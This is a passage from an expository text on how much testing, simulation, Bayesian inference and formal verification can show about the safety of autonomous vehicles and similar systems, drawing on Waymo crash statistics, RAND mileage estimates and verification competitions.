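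The second way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program from the same specification and let the majority decide each output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. A tester could confirm each version's failure rate in a few weeks and use it to calculate the system's.

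Without the assumption that the program versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Programmers who work separately can still find the same part of a problem difficult and make mistakes that show up on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would produce. Other researchers confirmed the result.

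The programs in that experiment were fairly unreliable, failing on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, so very good versions might still fail independently. But testing can't settle that either. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A tester could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, conclude that they were independent, and so estimate a failure rate for the system hundreds of times lower than the true one. Separate versions may well make a system safer, and the Boeing 777's use of different processors and compilers is a sensible precaution, but the benefit is hard to quantify.

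Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept less demanding reliability targets or give up on confirming reliability by experiment, and found neither option "very appealing". Authorities have mostly taken the second option. They kept the 10^-9 target for aircraft and approve software on evidence about how its developers designed and checked it.

### What a clean record predicts

If the shuttle has run for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure, managers usually want to know how likely it is to run another 1,000 without one, which is slightly different from what the rule of three provides.

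In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered how likely a system is to keep working after t hours without failure. If every failure rate is treated as equally plausible at the start, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require 99,000 failure-free hours.

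The formula follows from weighting each possible failure rate r by exp(-rt), the probability that a system with that rate would run for t hours without failing. High rates quickly become implausible, but rates around 1/t remain plausible because a system that fails about once in t hours often gets through its first t hours. Such a system is then quite likely to fail in the next t hours.

The result depends on the rather harsh starting assumption that every failure rate is equally plausible. Under this assumption, a rate between 1 and 2 failures an hour starts out as likely as one between 0 and 1, which few engineers would believe of a machine they had built with care. Littlewood and Strigini wanted to show how much confidence the operating record alone can justify. Anyone who trusts a system for much longer than it has already run must be relying on other evidence, and should say what it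 is.

### How far a driverless car must drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to driverless cars. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive to support three claims, and how long a fleet of 100 would take, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

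The least demanding claim is that the cars' failure rate is no higher than a benchmark, given that they have had no failures. The rule of three applies to this case. Real cars will have some failures, so a developer may instead want to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. This requires observing about 96 failures, because the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of failures, and (1.96/0.2)^2 is about 96. The third claim is that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The test for this claim is designed so that a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer has an 80 per cent chance of passing. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95 per cent confidence.

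| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than this rate, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20 per cent better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

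The mileage in the last row depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Showing a 5 per cent cut in the death rate takes 215 billion miles. By the same formula, showing a 50 per cent cut would take about 1.1 billion.

Kalra and Paddock treated the fatality rate of human drivers as fixed and known, which makes their estimates too low. The US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that was safer than the drivers of one decade might not be safer than those of the next. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone, and that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods.

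### Ways to claim more from less

A developer could try to infer the death rate from minor crashes, which are frequent enough to measure within months. In 2013 there were about 70 reported injuries for every death on US roads. If driverless cars had the same ratio, their injury rate would be a good guide to their death rate.

Nobody knows whether they do. Human drivers kill people largely through speeding, drink and distraction, whereas a driverless car may drive safely for years and then do something no sober driver would. In October 2025 a Waymo taxi mistakenly drove onto a San Francisco freeway that its software was not qualified for, and stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a car that swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people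 complained of back pain. In the statistics this counts as one injury crash, although it could easily have killed them.

The reply also helps a large fleet more than a small one. If the campus shuttle covers 100 miles a day, it will take 107 years to complete the 3.9 million injury-free miles in the table.

Another objection is that the argument from rarity does not apply to all safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles only one input a day and testers can run a case every tenth of a second, they could demonstrate a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour mission in 1.3 years. With one input a month, it would take 16 days. Few systems receive inputs so rarely, but a protection system that acts only in an emergency comes close. The one at Sizewell B has a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that would take 30,000 realistic demands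 without a failure, which is expensive but possible. Butler and Finelli confined their conclusion to real-time systems such as flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. That conclusion also covers the shuttle's planner, which makes ten decisions a second.

The most important objection is that engineers already have other evidence from reviewing the design, testing the components and perhaps running similar machines for years. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with a failure-free record. The engineer states how probable each failure rate seemed beforehand, multiplies each probability by exp(-rt), and rescales the results to add up to one. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and a small change to the probabilities nobody has thought about can make the result much too optimistic.

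Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The engineer makes only one or two statements that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever set of starting probabilities consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the shuttle's operator has to show that it fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. From design reviews and component tests, its engineers are 90 per cent sure that the true rate is at most once in 100,000 hours. They don't say what the rate might be otherwise. The least favourable assumption consistent with their belief is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is exactly one failure in 100,000 hours and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above one in 10,000. At that higher rate the shuttle misses its target, but it is more likely to get through a test without failing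 than at any other rate that misses the target.

After 8,300 hours without a failure, the good case has a likelihood of exp(-0.083), or 0.92, and the bad case exp(-0.83), or 0.44. Multiplied by their starting probabilities, these give 0.828 and 0.044. The good case now accounts for 95 per cent of the total, so the operator can be at least 95 per cent sure that the shuttle meets its target. The rule of three would have asked for 30,000 hours. (The two kinds of 95 per cent differ slightly in meaning. The Bayesian figure is a probability that the claim is true, while the other limits how often a bad system would pass.)

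The method does not help engineers who are 90 per cent sure only that the shuttle's failure rate meets the target. In the least favourable case, the rate is just below or just above the target. Failure-free hours are equally likely either way, so the engineers stay 90 per cent sure however long the test runs. To benefit from testing, they need grounds for believing that the rate is below the target by some margin.

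Prior evidence this strong also does not make the most demanding targets practical to test. If the operator had to show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, and the engineers were already 90 per cent sure of 10^-10, the test would shrink from 3 billion hours to 830 million.

Engineers can predict much higher reliability from the same failure-free operation if they believe that a component probably contains no dangerous fault at all. If they are 90 per cent sure of this, a component that has run for t hours without failing has at least a 97 per cent chance of running for another t hours without failing, compared with 50 per cent under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Such a belief may be reasonable for a small piece of logic that applies the brakes when an object comes too close, but not for the shuttle's perception network, which certainly misses some people under some conditions. All of these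 calculations assume the 90 per cent figure, which is a judgement that another engineer might dispute.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 test cars. Ten years later Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, was driving on a much larger scale. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

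Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injury crashes unreported to the police. On this basis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which anyone was injured and 95 per cent fewer in which anyone was seriously injured or killed. Waymo counts every such crash, whoever was at fault.

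The percentages come from very different numbers of crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes causing any injury over the same distance, and Waymo had about 183, a gap that chance could hardly explain. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the numbers are about 58 and 3. With only 3 crashes, the long-run average could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85 per cent fewer than 58, so the finding that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes is well supported, although the exact figure of 95 per cent is uncertain.

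Waymo chose the data and methods for this comparison. It publishes both, and its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed journals, but an outside check is still useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provided one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of their crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. The rest were too minor, such as crashes in which someone briefly complained of pain and then left the scene.

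That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities, a difference of 68 per cent. The gap varied widely between cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, the last year of the study, so the figure there is based on few miles and a handful of crashes could have produced it. It is not evidence that the cars were either worse or better than people in Austin.

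The study probably understates Waymo's advantage, because people fail to report about half of all crashes. The human rate includes only reported crashes, while Waymo's includes every crash that a driver should report. However, researchers had to judge how serious each crash was from a company's own short description, a method that Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

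A low crash rate is also not quite the same as a low failure rate. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light. Most of the 78 count as someone else's failure rather than a failure of Waymo's software. Cummings suspected that many rear-end collisions in 2023 happened after the car braked for obstacles that did not exist. The 2026 review found only a couple of possible cases of this, although it too relied on Waymo's descriptions.

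Conversely, the comparison leaves out some ways the software can fail. Waymo counts only crashes on surface streets in which something touches its car. It therefore excludes the pickup truck that fell from the freeway, because that crash did not happen on a surface street and nothing touched the Waymo car.

### What can be said about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two fatal crashes by the time the fleet had covered about 127 million miles, and noted that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-vehicle pile-up in San Francisco and the other was a crash in Tempe, near Phoenix. The Tempe crash appears to be the one Understanding AI describes, in which a motorcyclist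 ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car.

Waymo's own figures for the period up to June 2026 imply at most about three fatal crashes among those it counts, because its category for serious injury or worse includes deaths and contains about three crashes. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a further death in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man who was then either struck by a Waymo in the opposite lane or thrown against it.

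Two fatal crashes are far too few to reliably compare the fleet's death rate with the American average. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, quoted by Zipper, divided the 127 million miles by the two crashes and got one death in about 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one in about 80 million. But a fleet that averages one fatal crash every 18 million miles could plausibly have the same record, and so could one that averages one every 500 million.

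Raifman's division is also unfair to Waymo because it counts the whole death against Waymo's miles, although Waymo owned only one of the seven vehicles in the crash. The national figures count such a death against the miles of all seven vehicles. Waymo points out that the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a company's crashes per mile with the country's makes the company look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

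*We Absolutely Do Know That Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), a reply to Zipper, pointed to a risk of serious crashes some 80 to 90 per cent lower. The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. The evidence on injuries is strong, but the evidence on deaths is too thin to support a conclusion in either direction. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. With two deaths, the distance rises to about 580 million miles. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of such cars, has estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would take more than eight years to reach that total, though its fleet is growing.

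It is reasonable to expect that cars that cause so few serious injuries also kill no more people than human drivers do. This assumes that deaths and serious injuries have similar causes, which the miles driven so far have not confirmed.

### Why a record after release answers a different question

A regulator approving a new driverless car wants to know whether this version will be safe enough in this city. Waymo's record covers a succession of versions in five places where it had already chosen to operate. Waymo could collect that record only by exposing the public to the risk that a test before release is supposed to measure.

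Software versions matter because the rule of three assumes a constant failure rate. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, correctly noting that smaller groups would give less certain results. More than half of those miles date from after September 2025, so the total mostly reflects recent software, but an average over past releases cannot show that the latest one is as good. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update.

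A fleet as large as Waymo's can reset the count for injuries and still have enough data. It drives nearly 4 million miles a week. Over that distance it has two or three injury crashes at its present rate, and would have about 14 at the human rate. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would be noticeable within a week or two, but by then it would have caused a dozen or more additional crashes. Resetting the count for deaths would leave almost nothing to analyse.

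Waymo's safety record also depends on where its cars drove. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers in San Francisco have serious crashes at about four times the rate of those in Phoenix, so results from one city are a poor guide to the absolute risk in another. None of the five areas has much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. The cars can get help from remote staff, so the record may not hold for a service without such staff. The record is also weak evidence about other companies. Cruise, once Waymo's main competitor, closed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in 2023, so judging driverless cars by Waymo, which is still expanding, means judging them by the more successful company.

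Waymo likewise describes the crash comparison as a check after deployment, and says it uses a safety case to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot programmes to gather evidence, and rules that regulators revise as that evidence comes in. Simulated miles can add to the evidence before release, to the extent that the simulation is realistic.

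The campus shuttle covers just 36,500 miles a year. If it injures no one in that time, the rule of three excludes only injury rates more than about 107 times the rate for human drivers. If its engineers retrain the perception network over the summer, the count of injury-free miles restarts at zero.

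## What simulation and targeted search add

When the shuttle's engineers retrain its perception network over the summer, they can test the new version in millions of simulated encounters before it carries a passenger. Simulation harms nobody, and a thousand computers can run it at once. But most encounters on the campus are uneventful, so if the engineers simulate them in their real proportions, they still need a great many runs to measure a low failure rate.

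Suppose the shuttle hits someone in one encounter in a million, a failure probability p of 10^-6. By Kalra and Paddock's square-root rule, estimating p with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100 collisions, and therefore about 10^8 random runs. If each run covers 30 seconds and the simulator works in real time, one computer would need 95 years and a thousand would need about five weeks. A developer might do that once, but could hardly repeat it after every update. Estimating a probability of 10^-9 to the same precision would take a thousand times as long.

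### Drawing dangerous encounters more often

Importance sampling cuts the number of runs by making dangerous encounters common in the simulation and then correcting for it. The tester starts with a model P(x), which gives the probability of each encounter x on the real campus. The tester then chooses a second distribution, q(x), in which dangerous encounters are more frequent, and draws the n simulated encounters from that. A run that ends in a collision counts as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. This weight is small if the encounter is much rarer on the campus than in the simulation. The estimate is the average of the weighted results:

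p ≈ (1/n) × [I(x1)P(x1)/q(x1) + ... + I(xn)P(xn)/q(xn)]

Here I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives a nonzero probability to every encounter that could end in a collision.

Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked van in one encounter in 10,000, and the shuttle hits that person one time in 100. If it never hits anyone else, p is again 10^-6. The tester simulates the van scenario in half of the runs, so each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs the tester expects 10,000 van encounters and 100 collisions, which give an estimate of 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or 10^-6. The standard error is 10 per cent, as before, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

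This reduction in runs depends on knowing which kinds of encounter are dangerous. Suppose the shuttle also hits someone in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, perhaps because of a dark coat, which makes the true probability 1.1 × 10^-5. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 ordinary runs ends in a collision. The tester then reports about 10^-6, which is 11 times too low, with a misleadingly small calculated error. If one ordinary run does end in a collision, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 10^-4, about nine times too high. The estimates would average to the true probability over many repetitions, but the tester runs the test only once.

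Adaptive methods start with a rough proposal distribution q and improve it using the results of the first runs, as described in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). They can still miss a kind of failure if none of the early runs came close to it.

### A two-thousandfold saving on a simulated highway

Nobody can choose a good q by hand when many cars interact over a long drive. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose one. In their simulator, the surrounding cars mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them cut in or brake in front of the car under test, with a probability set during training.

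Such training usually fails because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the rest together. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining data became better at causing crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

The basic experiment tested a simulated car over 400 metres of two-lane highway. It crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million runs in natural traffic and about 3.2 times in 1,000 in the hostile traffic. After the researchers weighted the hostile-traffic results, the two crash rates agreed. To estimate the rate to within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, they needed 190 million natural runs but about 91,000 hostile ones, roughly 2,100 times fewer. They also carried out 234 million natural runs so they could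 check the weighted results, including crash types and impact speeds, against a direct count.

They then drove a real car, a Lincoln fitted with open-source driving software, on two test tracks among virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. By their calculation, natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million runs. Nobody could drive that many, so the track results cannot be checked against a direct count of crashes in natural traffic. A kind of crash that the network was not steering towards would also have had little chance of appearing in 156 runs.

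Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and suggest adding weather and other conditions later. The shuttle's engineers could not assume the same reduction in testing, because their main worry is whether the perception network recognises people in rain or low sun.

### Searching for failures without counting them

A developer who wants to repair the shuttle may care more about how it fails than how often. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to aircraft in *Adaptive Stress Testing*.

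In this method, a learning program chooses the chance events in a simulation step by step, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other aircraft. It earns a reward if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Each step also carries a penalty for improbable events, because without one the program could produce useless results, such as an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for anyone to avoid. Over thousands of runs, the program comes to favour choices that have scored well, while still trying others.

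Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They ran 100 searches, each from a different starting position of two aircraft. In 18 of the searches, they found a near-collision, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one and climbed towards the other.

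With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a near-collision. In some of these, the aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the system gave all three the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

The program was designed to bring the aircraft together, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. In random simulations of two-aircraft encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision about once in 5,700 encounters.

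When a search finds a failure, engineers can replay it exactly, look for the cause and check whether a repair works. When it finds nothing, they learn much less because, as Lee and colleagues point out, there may have been no near-collision to find or the program may have missed it. By contrast, 3 million random encounters without a collision support a claim, by the rule of three, that p is below 10^-6. The same number of search runs would not support any figure for p, because the program does not draw the encounters in known proportions.

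*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) reports that these methods tend to converge on a single type of failure, so even a successful search can leave others undiscovered. A search that finds no real failures is more informative if engineers plant faults in the software beforehand. If the search finds 19 of 20 planted faults and nothing else, that is some evidence that few similar faults remain, but not that the software is free of other kinds.

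### Scenarios written by language models

All these methods vary quantities that someone has listed in advance, and the crashes Cummings studied suggest that developers' lists omit important ones. A language model may help because its training text describes a huge range of events. It might well generate a scenario with a student pushing a wardrobe across the road, which few engineers would think to list.

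*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system of this kind that runs on a laptop. The language model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the machine and its surroundings, and writes a scenario in a structured format. A second model criticises the scenario, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the scenario and scores the result. If the scenario exposes a weakness, the system generates similar ones; otherwise, it generates a different kind. At the end, it groups the results to show which conditions trigger which weaknesses. Hodge and colleagues report that the system found more edge cases and more hazards than the baseline methods.

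This is still a search, with the same weakness when it finds nothing. Nobody knows how likely a language model is to produce a given scenario, or how often that scenario occurs on a real campus, so the tester can't weight the results to calculate a failure rate. The second model may also overlook the same things as the first. The simulator also has to be able to represent whatever the model invents. If a scenario needs a wardrobe and the simulator has none, an engineer has to build one before the scenario can be tested.

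### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as the shuttle braking hard for a cloud of steam. Hodge and colleagues explain that it sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. The table applies this to the shuttle, with the bottom row written from the viewpoint of someone who knows more than the engineers do.

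| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person crosses 15 metres ahead in daylight, and the shuttle stops | Steam from a heating vent makes the shuttle brake hard |
| Unknown | A student crosses in a bear costume, and the shuttle would stop | A student crosses behind a wardrobe on a trolley, and the shuttle would not stop |

Engineers test the known unsafe scenarios to find exactly where safe behaviour ends. They might vary the amount of steam until the shuttle stops braking for it. They also look for unknown unsafe scenarios, using simulation, search and driving on real roads. When they find one, they can change the design or narrow the operating domain so that it no longer arises. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level.

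A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how often unknown scenarios will turn up, even though nobody can count them. Suppose engineers have sorted the shuttle's 100,000 encounters into types, and 40 types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 40/100,000, or 0.04 per cent.

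Of the 100,000 encounters in the log, 40 are of a type that appears only once. Each of those would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99,999, so the next encounter should have about a 40 in 100,000 chance of being a new type.

At 500 encounters a day, the shuttle would meet a new type roughly every five days. Most would probably be harmless. But if the shuttle mishandled only one new type in a hundred, those failures alone would occur in 4 encounters per million, four times the rate in the first example.

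The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones come from the same mix as past ones, so a log from the summer holidays is a poor guide to the first week of term. The engineers also have to sort encounters consistently. If they divide "person with umbrella" by colour, more types will occur only once, and the estimate will rise even though the campus hasn't changed. The log has to come from real operation, because for simulated encounters the formula estimates only how often the simulator will produce something new.

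### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Testers often save effort by concentrating on the hardest scenarios, assuming that a system that handles those will also handle easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, based their method partly on this assumption. They tested four open-source autopilots in situations such as merging onto a main road, and chose only cases where a safe course of action existed, so that no crash could be attributed to an impossible situation.

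An automated driving system can handle a difficult case safely and still fail an easier one. In one set of tests, a car driven by the autopilot Apollo waited to merge while another car approached from 90 metres away. When a third car stood 5 to 30 metres beyond the merge, leaving little room, Apollo merged safely. When that car was 35 to 85 metres away, Apollo waited. When it was 90 metres away or more, which should be the easiest case, Apollo pulled out just as the approaching car reached the merge and hit it in the side.

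The same researchers found similar anomalies in newer autopilots, in which a neural network handles most of the steps from camera image to driving command. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports accidents or traffic violations for all four systems. One of them, InterFuser, had a top speed of only 18 km/h, lower than the shuttle's. It crashed in some merging tests even though it had passed harder versions of them. Five runs of one test produced four different verdicts, ranging from a safe merge to a collision. Such differences arose partly because the simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation.

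*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) draws the general conclusion that success in a difficult scenario does not guarantee success in an easier one, even if the tester merely removes obstacles or increases distances. This casts doubt on the value of worst-case testing for AI. The evidence comes from open-source autopilots in simulation, so it may not apply as strongly to mature commercial systems. The problem is not limited to cars driven by a single neural network, since Apollo has separate components for perception and planning.

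The shuttle's engineers therefore have to devote some test runs to encounters that look easy. Importance sampling makes these encounters rarer in the simulation, so an unexpected failure among them could distort the estimate in the same way as the collisions with people in dark coats.

### Simulated roads and real ones

Simulators have become more varied and realistic, but Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) described them in *Autonomics* as still "constrained and synthetic". If the shuttle's simulator does not model how steam reflects laser pulses, no number of runs will reveal that the shuttle brakes for steam. Lee and colleagues simulated aircraft with noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay. Real pilots also receive earlier warnings of nearby traffic, which the simulation left out, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced are even rarer than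 the model predicts. Such errors can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Any error in the traffic model carries over into the weights used in importance sampling. If the tester assumes that people step out from behind the van in one encounter in 10,000, but the real figure is one in 2,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate, and adding more runs does not correct the error. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with their simulated natural traffic. They built that traffic from recorded driving, which contains few examples of the rare behaviour that matters most.

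Simulation is more trustworthy for finding faults than for estimating how often they will cause harm. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which even a crude simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. If a search suggests that the shuttle fails to detect a person behind a wardrobe, engineers can check this in an afternoon by staging the scene with a dummy on a closed road. They have no comparable way to check an estimate of one collision in a million encounters.

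Sifakis argues that the number of miles driven in simulation, which manufacturers often cite, is weak evidence of safety on its own. A manufacturer would also have to explain how simulated miles correspond to real driving, and show which roads, traffic and weather they covered. There is no accepted measure of that coverage, so nobody can say how many simulated miles would be enough.

If the traffic model and the sensors were accurate, the rule of three would apply to simulated miles as it does to real ones. Sifakis's further claim that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence, even over a very large number of simulated miles, is therefore too strong in principle. In practice, a developer would have to show that the model is accurate for events that happen once in a million encounters, and recorded traffic contains very few of those.

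Simulated distance can be a misleading measure of how thoroughly a system has been tested. In a highway experiment by Feng and colleagues, 91,000 runs with hostile traffic covered about 36,000 kilometres and gave as precise an estimate as 76 million kilometres of natural traffic. Judged by distance alone, the less efficient method would look about 2,000 times more thorough.

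## What mathematical proof can and cannot establish

Testers can only test a sample of the situations the shuttle will encounter, and an autopilot that merges safely when the road ahead is nearly blocked may still crash when the road is clear. A mathematical proof can rule out such failures because it covers every case its assumptions allow, even when there are infinitely many.

A short proof can bound the shuttle's stopping distance. If the shuttle reacts as quickly and brakes at least as hard as assumed earlier, it stops from a speed of v metres per second within 0.5v + v²/6 metres. Both terms grow with v, so this distance is longest at the top speed, where it is about 11.5 metres. Calculating the distance at top speed is therefore enough to show that the shuttle stops short of any stationary object reported at 12 metres or more, whatever its speed.

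Such a proof establishes that a model of the system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Here the model is a point that slows down along a line, and the specification is that it stops before the object. The assumptions are the speed limit, the reaction time, the braking and a correct report of the distance. As Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, engineers often verify a model because the system itself is too complex. The result applies to the real shuttle only as far as the shuttle behaves like the model.

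### Three methods

Model checking suits systems with a limited number of states. A program starts from the initial state, follows every possible transition, and checks that a property holds in each state it reaches, for example that the doors are never open while the shuttle is moving. If it finds a violation, it reports the steps that led to it. A whole system again has too many states to check, so engineers apply the method to a simplified part of it. Farrell and colleagues describe how researchers model-checked the high-level rules that determine when a domestic robot, the Care-O-bot, moves, speaks or changes its lights.

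In theorem proving, a person or a program writes a claim and its proof in formal logic, and software called a proof assistant checks that every step follows. The proof uses symbols instead of examining states one by one, so a single theorem can cover all speeds and distances. Such proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert labour. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a small kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what other software may do.

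Neural-network verification starts from a set of inputs, such as every version of a photograph in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. The verifier calculates a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer, through to the network's outputs. If the lower bound for "person" is above the upper bound for every other answer, "person" scores highest for every picture in the set. The bounds are often too loose to prove this, because the verifier may combine one neuron's highest value with another's lowest even though no picture in the set produces both. It then splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates the bounds for each.

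### How large a network can be

In early work on verifying neural networks, researchers in 2017 checked small networks that issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network had five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some checks took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 of these problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

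The competition had eleven teams in 2026, up from eight the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* for the earlier figure. The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for this network. These properties covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

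The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet the winning tool settled only 123 of their 200 problems. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36. The winner did better on a much reduced object detector that works on images 52 pixels square, proving 66 of 72 properties.

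Almost all the verification results for images are local, meaning that each covers one picture and others that differ from it only slightly, for example by 1/255 in brightness, which a person cannot see. A pedestrian taking one step changes the picture far more, because some pixels switch from the colour of a coat to the colour of the road. If the shuttle's engineers verified 5,000 photographs in this way, they would know how the network treats those photographs and nearly identical ones, but they would still have no proof of how it treats a student in a bear costume.

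Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network, which sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5 per cent of them right. For 66 per cent of the photographs, a verifier could prove that the answer stays right under changes of up to 2/255. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 got 57.2 per cent of the photographs right, and the verifier's proofs covered 35.5 per cent.

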